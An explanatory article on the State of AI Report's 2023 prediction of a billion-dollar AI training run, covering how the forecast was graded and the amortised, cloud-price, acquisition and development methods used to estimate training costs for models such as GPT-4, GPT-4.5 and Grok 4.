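# The State of AI Report's 2023 prediction of a training run costing over $1 billion

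## The prediction and how it was graded

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on AI research, business, politics and safety. Nathan Benaich, founder of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published it since 2018, at first with the investor Ian Hogarth and from 2023 with his firm's staff. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Benaich calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it, but Air Street Capital invests in AI companies, and the 2023 edition includes a notice of its authors' conflicts of interest.

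In the sixth edition, of 12 October 2023, Benaich predicted that within a year some group would spend more than $1 billion to train a single AI model. The seventh edition, of 10 October 2024, lists the prediction as a miss, which the authors have since described as "overtaken by events". Judging the forecast requires a definition of training cost and a figure for an actual model, and neither the grade nor the comment includes these.

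### What a training run involves

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developer trains it on text split into words and word fragments called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to make similar errors less likely. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. A training run is one continuous use of a computing cluster for this work. A single processor would take too long, so developers split the arithmetic among thousands of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which run together for weeks or months.

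Training runs were growing quickly around the time of the forecast. Meta trained the largest version of LLaMA, released in February 2023, on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days, or roughly 1 million chip-hours, according to company figures quoted in *State of AI Report* (Benaich, 2023). For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) gives 16,000 H100s, a faster chip. It also mentions a 54-day stretch of training in which the job broke down an average of 8.6 times a day. That stretch alone comes to about 21 million chip-hours.

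Chips account for much of the expense. Benaich and Chalmers describe two deals in which brokers supplied H100s to Chinese buyers. In one, the broker paid $180 million for 4,800 chips, or $37,500 each. In the other, a cluster of 2,400 sold for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At those prices, buying 16,000 H100s would cost $600 million to $800 million. This is a rough estimate based on press reports and not adjusted for inflation, and Meta still had the chips after the run. It also excludes electricity and researchers' pay.

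### What the forecast left open

The forecast is the fifth of ten on the 2023 list. Benaich expected the "GenAI scaling craze" to lead some group to "spend >$1B to train a single large-scale model". GenAI is short for generative AI, and scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them with more data and computation. Perrigo (2023) also recorded the sentence in TIME the night before the report was published, in *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, with "more than" written out. In his launch essay for Air Street Press (2023), Benaich shortened it to "$1 billion+ models".

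The amount and the deadline are clear, but almost everything else in the sentence is open to argument, beginning with "spend". It could mean the price of the cluster, the share of the cluster's value that the run used up, the rent a cloud provider would charge for the same hours, or the full cost of developing the model, including staff. These amounts can differ greatly. For instance, Benaich and Chalmers give $10 million, without a breakdown, as the cost of DBRX, a model that the software company Databricks trained on just over 3,000 Nvidia chips. That figure cannot include buying the chips, which would cost more than $100 million at H100 prices.

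"Train" might cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, or also the earlier experiments and failed attempts and the later fine-tuning. "Single" is ambiguous because developers build models in families. Meta trained Llama 3 in several sizes on about 15 trillion tokens, which could count as one model or several. The wording also doesn't require a finished model, so a company that had spent $1.1 billion on a run would have literally fulfilled the prediction even if the run had failed or was still in progress in October 2024.

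The prediction was hard to verify because the labs most likely to fulfil it had just stopped publishing the details needed to estimate the cost of a training run. In the same edition, Benaich described a "culture of opacity" at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware and the computation used to train it. Google had withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2, and Anthropic had issued no technical report on its Claude models. The prediction also didn't name anyone whose word would settle the question.

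More careful drafting would have helped, up to a point. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, had a market on nearly the same question, *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* Its rules counted only runs completed in 2024 that cost at least $1 billion in nominal dollars, with most of the cost falling in that year. The cost included new spending on hardware, electricity, staff, data and fine-tuning for that model, but not model testing, legal fees, licences or fines. Commenters still doubted that anyone could resolve the market. One pointed out that OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training in 2022 and the public learned of it only in 2023. Another asked whether a failed billion-dollar attempt and its repaired successor would count as one run or two. At one point while the market was open, traders put the chance of no such run at 73%.

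### The grade

Benaich and Chalmers graded the 2023 predictions on slide 10 of the 2024 deck. They marked the billion-dollar forecast "NO" and commented, "Not quite yet - let's give it another year". They gave no estimate for any training run and cited no source. Of the ten predictions, they graded five as hits, two as partials and three as misses.

| 2023 forecast, shortened | Grade | Evidence in the 2024 deck |
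|---|---|---|
| Hollywood-grade production uses generative AI for visual effects | Hit | Netflix and HBO productions did, "largely badly" |
| Authorities investigate a generative AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election | Partial | "Not yet, but there's still time" |
| Self-improving agents beat the best results in a complex environment | Miss | Not yet, despite promising work |
| Tech listings revive, including a major AI company | Partial | The chip company Cerebras has filed to go public |
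| A group spends more than $1 billion to train one model | Miss | "Not quite yet - let's give it another year" |
| US or UK competition regulator investigates the Microsoft/OpenAI deal | Hit | Both are investigating |
| Little progress on global governance beyond voluntary commitments | Hit | Commitments from two summits remain voluntary |
| Financial institutions launch debt funds for GPUs | Miss | Rumours of GPUs in exchange for equity, none of debt |
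| AI-generated song reaches the Billboard top ten or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | Hit | A song from the year before; another at number 27 in Germany |
| Large AI company acquires a chip company focused on inference (running trained models) | Hit | OpenAI's chief executive reportedly raising money; four technology companies building their own chips |

The authors grade their own predictions. State of AI Report (2026) sets out three possible grades, hit, partial and miss, each given with a one-line justification. A partial is for a forecast that had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as a threshold "approached but not crossed". Through the 2026 edition, the authors had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Outsiders who bet on the predictions have tended to accept these grades for lack of a better option. For example, the creator of Manifold's *10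 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* promised to follow the authors' rulings strictly and apologised in advance for any frustration.

The billion-dollar grade looks severe compared with those of neighbouring predictions. The election forecast earned half credit with a comment that means almost the same thing, that the event has not happened but still may. The half credit is partly excusable because Americans voted on 5 November 2024, nearly four weeks after the deck came out, so the election forecast's period had not quite ended. But the deck cites no investigation of any kind, and an event that has not begun has hardly failed just one condition, so "pending" would have been the accurate label.

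Benaich's own words at the time make the "NO" harder to explain. Discussing OpenAI's lack of profit in the launch essay for the 2024 edition, *The State of AI Report 2024*, Benaich (2024) wrote that training runs were beginning to cost "hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions". Costs in the hundreds of millions would mean the industry was approaching the threshold, giving the forecast some claim to a partial grade, while costs in the billions would make it correct. However, the essay names no run, and "if not billions" is a phrase people use without a particular figure in mind. The remark is therefore weak evidence that anyone had spent $1 billion on a model, but somewhat better evidence that the grade did not rest on a worked estimate.

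The State of AI Report had also graded an earlier prediction using unconfirmed reports. In 2022 it predicted that someone would train a leading language model on ten times more data than DeepMind's Chinchilla. Benaich graded this "YES" in 2023, writing "We don't know for sure" and citing reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. That was 9.3 times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, slightly less than predicted. A year later, the report gave no cost figure when it graded the $1 billion prediction.

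The prediction about an AI-generated song was graded a hit on even looser grounds. Reaching number 27 in Germany meets neither of the stated conditions, and the other song, "Heart on My Sleeve", came out in the spring of 2023, before the prediction was made. On the archive page for *State of AI Report 2023*, Benaich (2023) defends separate grades as a guard against "rounding a nearby event into a complete success", which fairly describes how the song prediction was graded.

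A forecaster who names a threshold should have to show that somebody crossed it, and in October 2024 the State of AI Report had no evidence that anyone had. By that standard "NO" is the right grade, and several of the report's other grades are too generous. But the companies that have the evidence keep it to themselves, so its absence doesn't show that no run crossed the threshold, and the report's one-line comment doesn't acknowledge this. The AI Futures Project, a research group, was more open about the same difficulty when it graded its expectations about the largest training run, after publishing a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, and called the uncertainty "extremely wide". That estimate concerns computation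 and not dollars, but it lets readers see what the graders believed and how firmly.

### "Overtaken by events"

The forecast never received a new grade after the extra year. None of the ten predictions in the 2024 edition is about the cost of training, and the 2025 edition graded those ten. The online scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), still lists the forecast as a miss, with the comment about another year.

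State of AI Report returned to the prediction in 2026, in an account of its own accuracy. It says that what its misses have in common is "Timing, more than direction", and gives the billion-dollar forecast as one of two examples: "Graded a miss a year later, then overtaken by events." This most naturally means that some group has since spent the money, but the report does not say which group, on what model, when, or how much, and it gives no source. The other example is a 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report graded that a miss in 2019 and cites the export controls of 2022 as the development that later bore it out. Readers can check that example, but the report names no later event that would show whether the training-run prediction was early or wrong.

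They do not ask for the grade to be changed. They write that a one-year deadline penalises predictions made too early, and that it should, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". This is a sound reason to grade the prediction as a miss, whatever happened after October 2024. But it is slightly inconsistent with the comment on the 2024 slide, which offered the forecast a second year that the rules do not provide for.

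In the same account, the authors promise never to edit a prediction's original wording after publication. Their own scorecard contradicts this for the chip forecast. In 2023 Benaich predicted that a large AI company "acquires" an inference-focused chip company. The 2024 deck changed this to "acquires or builds", and the authors counted it as a hit on evidence that includes no acquisition. The scorecard prints the broader version as the forecast and notes in the comment that the 2024 deck broadened it. Benaich (2024) explains in *State of AI Report 2024* that keeping the original thresholds stops anyone from later replacing a specific prediction with a broader one that is easier to satisfy. The scorecard does keep the October 2023 wording of the billion-dollar forecast, including its gaps.

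## Four ways to count the cost of a training run

Four months before the State of AI Report graded its forecast, researchers from Stanford University and Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, published a method for estimating the cost of training. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run used up only about $40 million in hardware value and electricity.

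### Amortised cost

A company that trains a model for three months still has the chips afterwards, so counting their full price towards one model overstates its cost. Cottier and colleagues prefer to count only the share of the hardware's value used up during the run, called the amortised cost, and add the cost of energy. Epoch AI still records training costs this way in its database of models, in 2023 dollars.

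The calculation starts with the price of one installed chip. This is the price of a GPU multiplied by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, a ratio averaged from three generations of Nvidia chips, and by 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers. The calculation then reduces this price for the chip's age, on the reasoning that a chip loses value once newer ones do the same work for less money. The rate of depreciation, r, is 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, which is how fast GPU performance per dollar had historically improved. A chip that is a year old when training starts therefore counts at 72% of its original price.

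The hardware cost of the run is then:

starting value per chip × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × r ln 10

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours to chip-years. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so r ln 10 is 0.322, and each chip-year costs about 32% of the chip's starting value. This is a straight-line approximation of an exponential curve on which a chip loses 28% over a year, but the two are close for runs of a few months. The paper uses the approximation because it needs only a run's total chip-hours, which can often be estimated without knowing how many chips the developer used or for how long.

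The estimated energy cost is the server's rated power multiplied by the fraction of that power it draws on average (75% for GPUs), a factor of 1.1 or 1.25 for cooling and power distribution, the hours of use, and the industrial price of electricity.

In an invented example, a company buys 100,000 new chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, and uses them for their first 100 days. That is 240 million chip-hours, or about 27,400 chip-years. Multiplying by $40,000 and by 0.322 gives an amortised hardware cost of about $353 million. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, gives a power rating of 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight Nvidia H100s. If the company's chips drew as much power as H100s, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $20 million.

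The result depends on the depreciation rate. An r of 0.14 means performance per dollar improves by 38% a year, but Epoch AI has since estimated 49% a year for chips sold from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the invented run would use up about $437 million of hardware. The $40,000 price is also low for H100s. Epoch AI puts the chip alone at $30,000 in 2023, or about $60,000 with the multipliers for servers and networking. With the $60,000 price and the original r, the hardware would cost about $530 million, still well short of $1 billion.

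### Cloud-price cost

The cloud-price cost is the run's chip-hours multiplied by what a cloud provider would charge per chip-hour. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the invented run would cost $600 million. That price already includes electricity, networking and the provider's profit, so there is no separate energy term.

Cottier and colleagues asked several cloud providers for quotes and found that large customers could pay much less than the advertised rates, so they default to the advertised price for a three-year commitment, even for developers who may have rented for less time. Their cloud-price estimates were still about twice their amortised estimates on average, and they consider the cloud-price estimates too high for developers who own their chips. The gap can close when rents fall. For Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, Epoch AI got a median of $490 million by both methods,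 assuming a rent of about $2 per H100-hour.

This difference explains why the same researchers have published two costs for GPT-4. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million. Cottier and Rahman led the work on both estimates, which are based on cloud prices and adjusted for inflation. The survey also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put GPT-4's training cost at more than $100 million. This is the only GPT-4 figure here that comes from the company, and it has no breakdown.

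Cottier and colleagues prefer amortised cost, which makes sense for a company like Google that owns its chips. It is less clearly right for the forecast, which is about what a group would "spend". A developer that rents its chips spends the rent, while the cloud provider bears the depreciation. Cottier and colleagues match OpenAI's models with Microsoft's cloud prices because the two companies are partners.

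### Acquisition cost

Acquisition cost is the full price of the chips, servers and networking used for the run, whatever happens to them later. It is $4 billion for the invented run and an estimated $800 million for GPT-4.

If Benaich meant acquisition cost by "spend", the forecast carried little risk. GPT-4's hardware would have needed to cost only 25% more to reach $1 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year from 2019 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate, a cluster like GPT-4's would have passed $1 billion about four months after the model's release in March 2023, before Benaich made the prediction. A company has to raise this money before it can train anything, so acquisition cost is a good guide to who can afford to compete. But it overstates the cost of a single model, since the same cluster can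 train several more.

### Development cost

The measures described so far cover only the final training run. Development cost also includes experiments, failed attempts, evaluation, fine-tuning and research staff pay.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this range on a few cases. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added about 14% to the computation used for the largest one. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration, smaller models accounted for about 63% of the computation. The Meta team behind OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3, put the project's total cost at roughly twice that of its largest run. Cottier and colleagues set the upper limit at 4 because they judged that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

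Staff are the other large cost. For the four models studied in detail (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. The staff numbers come from published lists of contributors, which may explain some of the spread. Google listed 941 people for Gemini Ultra and OpenAI 284 for GPT-4. The paper warns against applying these percentages to later models.

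They estimate that the whole development of GPT-4 used up $90 million of hardware value. If that was 47–64% of the total cost, GPT-4 cost about $140 million to $190 million to develop. Altman's "more than $100 million" would fit this range, but it exceeds both the amortised and the cloud-price estimates for the final run.

For the invented run, multiplying $353 million by 1.2 to 4 gives about $420 million to $1.4 billion, before staff pay. So the run could cost more or less than $1 billion depending only on how much the company experimented first. With the median factor of 2.2, the hardware comes to $777 million. Adding staff and energy costs in the same proportions as for the four models would raise the total to between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion.

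| Measure | GPT-4 (estimates) | Invented run | Does the invented run pass $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost plus energy | $40 million | About $373 million | No |
| Cloud-price cost | $78 million | $600 million | No |
| Development cost, hardware only | $90 million | $0.42–1.4 billion | Depends on the experiments |
| Development cost with staff and energy | About $140–190 million | $1.2–1.7 billion at the median factor | Yes |
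| Acquisition cost | $800 million | $4 billion | Yes |

Newer evidence suggests that the factor of 1.2 to 4 may be too low. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared companies' total spending on research computation with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai, so total spending was about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs. But the total covers all of a company's research over the period, including basic research and models it never released. A company could justify quite different choices about how much of that spending to assign to any one model.

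### The trend and the October 2024 deadline

Cottier and colleagues also measured how quickly costs were rising, using estimates of amortised cost plus energy for more than 40 frontier models. They counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training computation when it came out. Since 2016 the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The rate was similar when they used the top three, five or twenty models instead of ten. If that growth continued, the largest runs would pass $1 billion by about the start of 2027, more than two years after the forecast's deadline.

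This study came out after Benaich made the prediction in October 2023 but before he and Chalmers graded it a year later. Its estimates support their "NO", for which the slide gave no numerical support. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 at an estimated cost of $40 million. If costs grew 2.4 times a year for the 19 months to October 2024, a leading run would cost about $160 million, or about $215 million at the top of the interval, 2.9 times a year. Reaching $1 billion by the deadline required a 25-fold increase, or growth of about 7.7 times a year. Starting from the cloud-price estimate of $78 million, growth of 2.4 times a year would bring the cost to about $310 million.

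Any company that had spent $1 billion on a final run would have been about two years ahead of the trend. That is possible, so this doesn't prove that nobody did.

Training costs have grown faster in recent years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, explains that Epoch AI measured this rate from 2020 and the 2.4-times rate from 2016. At 3.5 times a year, the cost would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to about $290 million in October 2024 and $1 billion in October 2025. The prediction would then come true a year late, at the end of the extra year that Benaich and Chalmers suggested.

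The cost of a run can also grow faster than the cost of the cluster, because a longer run uses up more of the cluster's value. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes some of the difference between its 1.9-times growth rate and Cottier and colleagues' 2.4-times rate to longer training runs, which had been lengthening by 1.4 times a year. The paper also cites rising staff costs, but these cannot explain the difference because the 2.4-times rate excludes staff.

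Cottier and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their estimates. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, which it had never sold, so there was no purchase price. The researchers instead took the geometric mean of each chip's estimated manufacturing cost and the estimated price of a GPU with similar performance. For the fourth-generation TPU, these were about $2,200 and $12,100, which gave a mean of about $5,200. The researchers also left out the cost of acquiring training data and of data centre infrastructure beyond the servers and networking, including the buildings.

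Omitting these costs makes the estimates too low, and the authors say runs could reach $1 billion before 2027 if their figures are biased. They tested the method on two models with reported costs. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, at $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours. The authors' cloud-price estimate was $1.5 million, and their amortised estimate was $0.7 million, about 65% too low. They worked out from the BLOOM project's budget and energy use that its final run cost about $1.2 million. Their amortised estimate for that run was under $1 million, and their cloud-price estimate was about $2 million.

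Two small models from 2022 are weak evidence about GPT-4. But if the $40 million estimate were too low by the same proportion as the one for OPT-175B, GPT-4's final run would have cost about $113 million. With growth of 2.4 times a year, costs would then have reached about $450 million by October 2024, still less than half the forecast's $1 billion threshold.

### Converting computation into dollars

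All of these calculations except acquisition cost need the run's chip-hours, which developers often keep secret. Analysts may still have an estimate of the run's total computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Denain and Wu convert it into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed achieved in training, which is below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives the useful FLOP one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the total FLOP by this number gives chip-hours.

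Suppose the invented run used chips with the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and achieved 40% utilisation. Its 240 million chip-hours would amount to about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who knew only that total and correctly assumed 40% utilisation and a price of $2.50 per chip-hour would again get $600 million. According to Epoch AI's guide, large runs typically achieve 30–50% utilisation. Assuming 50% would lower the estimate to $480 million, and 30% would raise it to $800 million.

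Denain and Wu use rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so their formula gives a cloud-price cost. Replacing the rental price with hourly depreciation, about $1.47 per chip in the invented example, would give the amortised hardware cost.

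## Estimates for actual training runs

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made some of the most specific public claims about billion-dollar training runs before the deadline. He forecast such runs in 2023, and by April 2024 he said they were under way. In these remarks he didn't name the companies or models involved or explain how he calculated the cost.

### Amodei's statements

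In August 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, suggested that GPT-4 and Claude 2 cost something like $100 million. Amodei replied that this "general order of magnitude in very broad terms is not wrong". He expected spending on the largest models to rise by "like a factor of 100 or something", which would mean about $10 billion, but he gave no date. It was Patel who used the phrase "$10 billion training runs", when he asked how Anthropic would keep up in two to three years. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, attributes to Amodei a firmer forecast from the same month: models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model".

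Amodei and Midha (2023) discussed the same growth in *Improving AI*, a conversation posted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on 25 September 2023. Amodei estimated that the most expensive existing models cost "about $100M, plus or minus a factor of 2". He thought that "multiple players" would probably have models "on the order of $1B" in 2024, and that some models in 2025 would cost several billion dollars, "perhaps even $10B". Benaich published the State of AI Report's prediction 17 days later. One group would be enough to fulfil that prediction, but it would have to spend at least $1 billion, whereas Amodei had given only an order of magnitude.

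In *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show released on 12 April 2024, Amodei said that existing models cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two or three. He said models then in training, due later that year or early in 2025, were "closer in cost to $1 billion. So that's already happening." He expected costs nearer $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The Decoder quotes this passage in *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*.

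Amodei repeated the claim in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), a podcast interview dated 26 June, saying "There are models in training today that are more like a billion." He also thought training of $10 billion models could start in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported the remark in *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*. The headline omits "more like", but the article gives the cost as "up to $1 billion", which would fall short of the forecast of over $1 billion.

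The April and June remarks are the closest thing to a report that someone had fulfilled the prediction before October 2024, but they are imprecise. Amodei was comparing powers of ten, and on that scale the midpoint between $100 million and $1 billion is about $316 million, so a $400 million run would be "closer" to $1 billion. If he meant one of Anthropic's own runs, $1 billion would have been more than twice the $433 million it spent on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Amodei was also still raising money for larger models, which gave him a reason to describe billion-dollar runs as normal.

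### OpenAI's spending in 2024

OpenAI's reported finances suggest smaller runs. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2024, when it rented nearly all its chips from cloud providers. Documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, and journalists later saw, show totals of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research computing, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research computing costs incurred in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion for research and development.

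That total is uncertain because the documents' figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections, and outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates "training" from "research". If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion by the same reasoning.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025, since models usually come out some months after training. For most of them, it estimated the computation used and converted this into the cost of renting chips. It estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $14 million to $70 million on H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

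GPT-4.5 was much larger, and Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster used to train it than about the amount of computation. The estimate uses 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days of training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The chip range is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives a cost of about $390 million at cloud prices.

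About $500 million of the $5 billion went to all the final training runs combined. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

When MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, Denain and Wu tested whether this division was peculiar to OpenAI. According to the listing documents, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a recent 12-month period, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from what the companies had published about their models, again allowing three months between spending and release. By their estimate, final runs made up 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both higher than OpenAI's share.

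MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, although this is too low because the total still includes research on them. Z.ai's total leaves out computing on hardware the company owns. The comparison is good evidence that final runs usually take a minority of research spending, but weaker evidence for the $500 million figure, because OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large as either company's.

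### The grade under each measure

If only final runs count, these estimates support the "NO" in the 2024 deck. All of OpenAI's final runs together cost about half of the $1 billion threshold. Even if OpenAI had spent 22.6% of its research computing budget on final runs, as MiniMax did, the total would have been $1.13 billion, and a single model would have had to account for nearly all of it to pass the threshold.

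GPT-4.5 is the model most likely to overturn the grade. OpenAI released it in February 2025, but Epoch AI thinks the run probably started in May 2024 and ended that September, just before the deadline. The run would have cost $1.19 billion if all three inputs were at the top of their ranges, which is unlikely. If the inputs vary independently and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the run cost more than $1 billion is about 3%.

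Other companies' models also appear to have cost less than $1 billion. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its dataset to pass an estimated 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, also released in February 2025. That much compute takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. These figures would not include a billion-dollar run that failed or was never disclosed. At OpenAI, any such run would have to be part of the $4.5 billion that did not go to final runs for released models.

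Under the development reading, the prediction probably came true. GPT-4.5 would have passed $1 billion if it accounted for a fifth of OpenAI's $5 billion in research computing. Cottier and colleagues put total computing costs for development at 1.2 to 4 times the cost of the final run, which gives $470 million to $1.6 billion. Their median of 2.2 gives about $860 million, so staff pay would need to add only $140 million to reach $1 billion. Denain and Wu's ratios give even higher estimates. The main doubt is timing, since OpenAI may have spent some of the money on fine-tuning and testing between October 2024 and the model's release.

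The GPT-4.5 training run very likely passed $1 billion if the full cost of acquiring its cluster is counted. At Epoch AI's 2023 price of about $60,000 per installed H100, the cluster would have cost $2.4 billion to $6 billion. Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI used, so the prediction's "some group" would have to be Microsoft, or the two companies together.

### Grok 4 and later models

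The largest detailed estimate for a final training run since the deadline is Epoch AI's figure of $490 million for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's disclosures about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much larger Grok 4's run was. It then multiplied those hours by a cloud rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour.

The other method, amortised cost plus energy, also requires an estimate of the electricity used. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI roughly doubled this for the other equipment in the cluster, added 20% for cooling and power conversion, and assumed that average power use was three-quarters of the maximum. This gives about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or 310 gigawatt-hours for the run. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $25 million to $62 million, which leaves roughly $430 million to $465 million of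 the total as depreciation.

The two methods agree, but both depend on the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI warns rests largely on vague public statements by xAI. That number would have to be about twice as high for the run to reach $1 billion. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions a claim that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, which at 40% utilisation would take about 700 million H100-hours and cost $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. Transformer calls the claim dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10^26 FLOP.

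Grok 4's acquisition cost is well over $1 billion. Supplying its 246 million chip-hours over a full year would take about 28,000 H100s, which would cost $1.7 billion installed, and a shorter run would need more chips. Its development cost probably also exceeds $1 billion, since twice the cost of the final run is $980 million before staff pay.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts GPT-4.5's cost slightly below Grok 4's, in line with the midpoint of about $390 million. However, it also uses $200 million for most of GPT-4.5's training in an illustration, so its figures for the model are only approximate. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the highest cost in Epoch AI's model database was still in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars in July 2026. Poleg describes it as roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, which would be about $400 million. The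 database has cost estimates for only some models.

These figures are far below what Amodei expected. He had spoken of models costing as much as $10 billion in 2025, about 20 times the estimate for Grok 4.

As of December 2026, no sourced figure for the final training run of any named model exceeded $1 billion, in either amortised or cloud-price cost. Grok 5 may be the best candidate. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, said in its May 2026 listing documents that it was training the model at Colossus II, a data centre in Memphis. The documents give capital spending only by business segment, so the cost of a particular run cannot be worked out from them. The AI segment, which includes the social network X, spent $5.6 billion on capital projects in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

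Two other figures in the documents suggest that a billion-dollar final run was feasible by then. The AI segment recorded $1.5 billion of depreciation and amortisation in the first quarter of 2026. Some of that may be for assets other than chips, but a run that occupied most of the segment's hardware for several months could account for $1 billion of depreciation. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. A single run using that much capacity would cost more than $1 billion at cloud prices within a month.

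OpenAI could also afford such a run. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If it divided the money as in 2024, about $3.7 billion would go to final training runs, but OpenAI's choices in 2025 give reason to doubt that the split stayed the same.

### Why final runs grew more slowly than budgets

OpenAI's research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did.

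The main reason was a change in training methods. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. They then found they could greatly improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software rewards successful answers. Epoch AI estimates that developers using these techniques could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to get the performance that previously required $200 million and $2 million.

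OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, more specially prepared training problems and more time, while Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI instead scaled up post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably still used more computation in total than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

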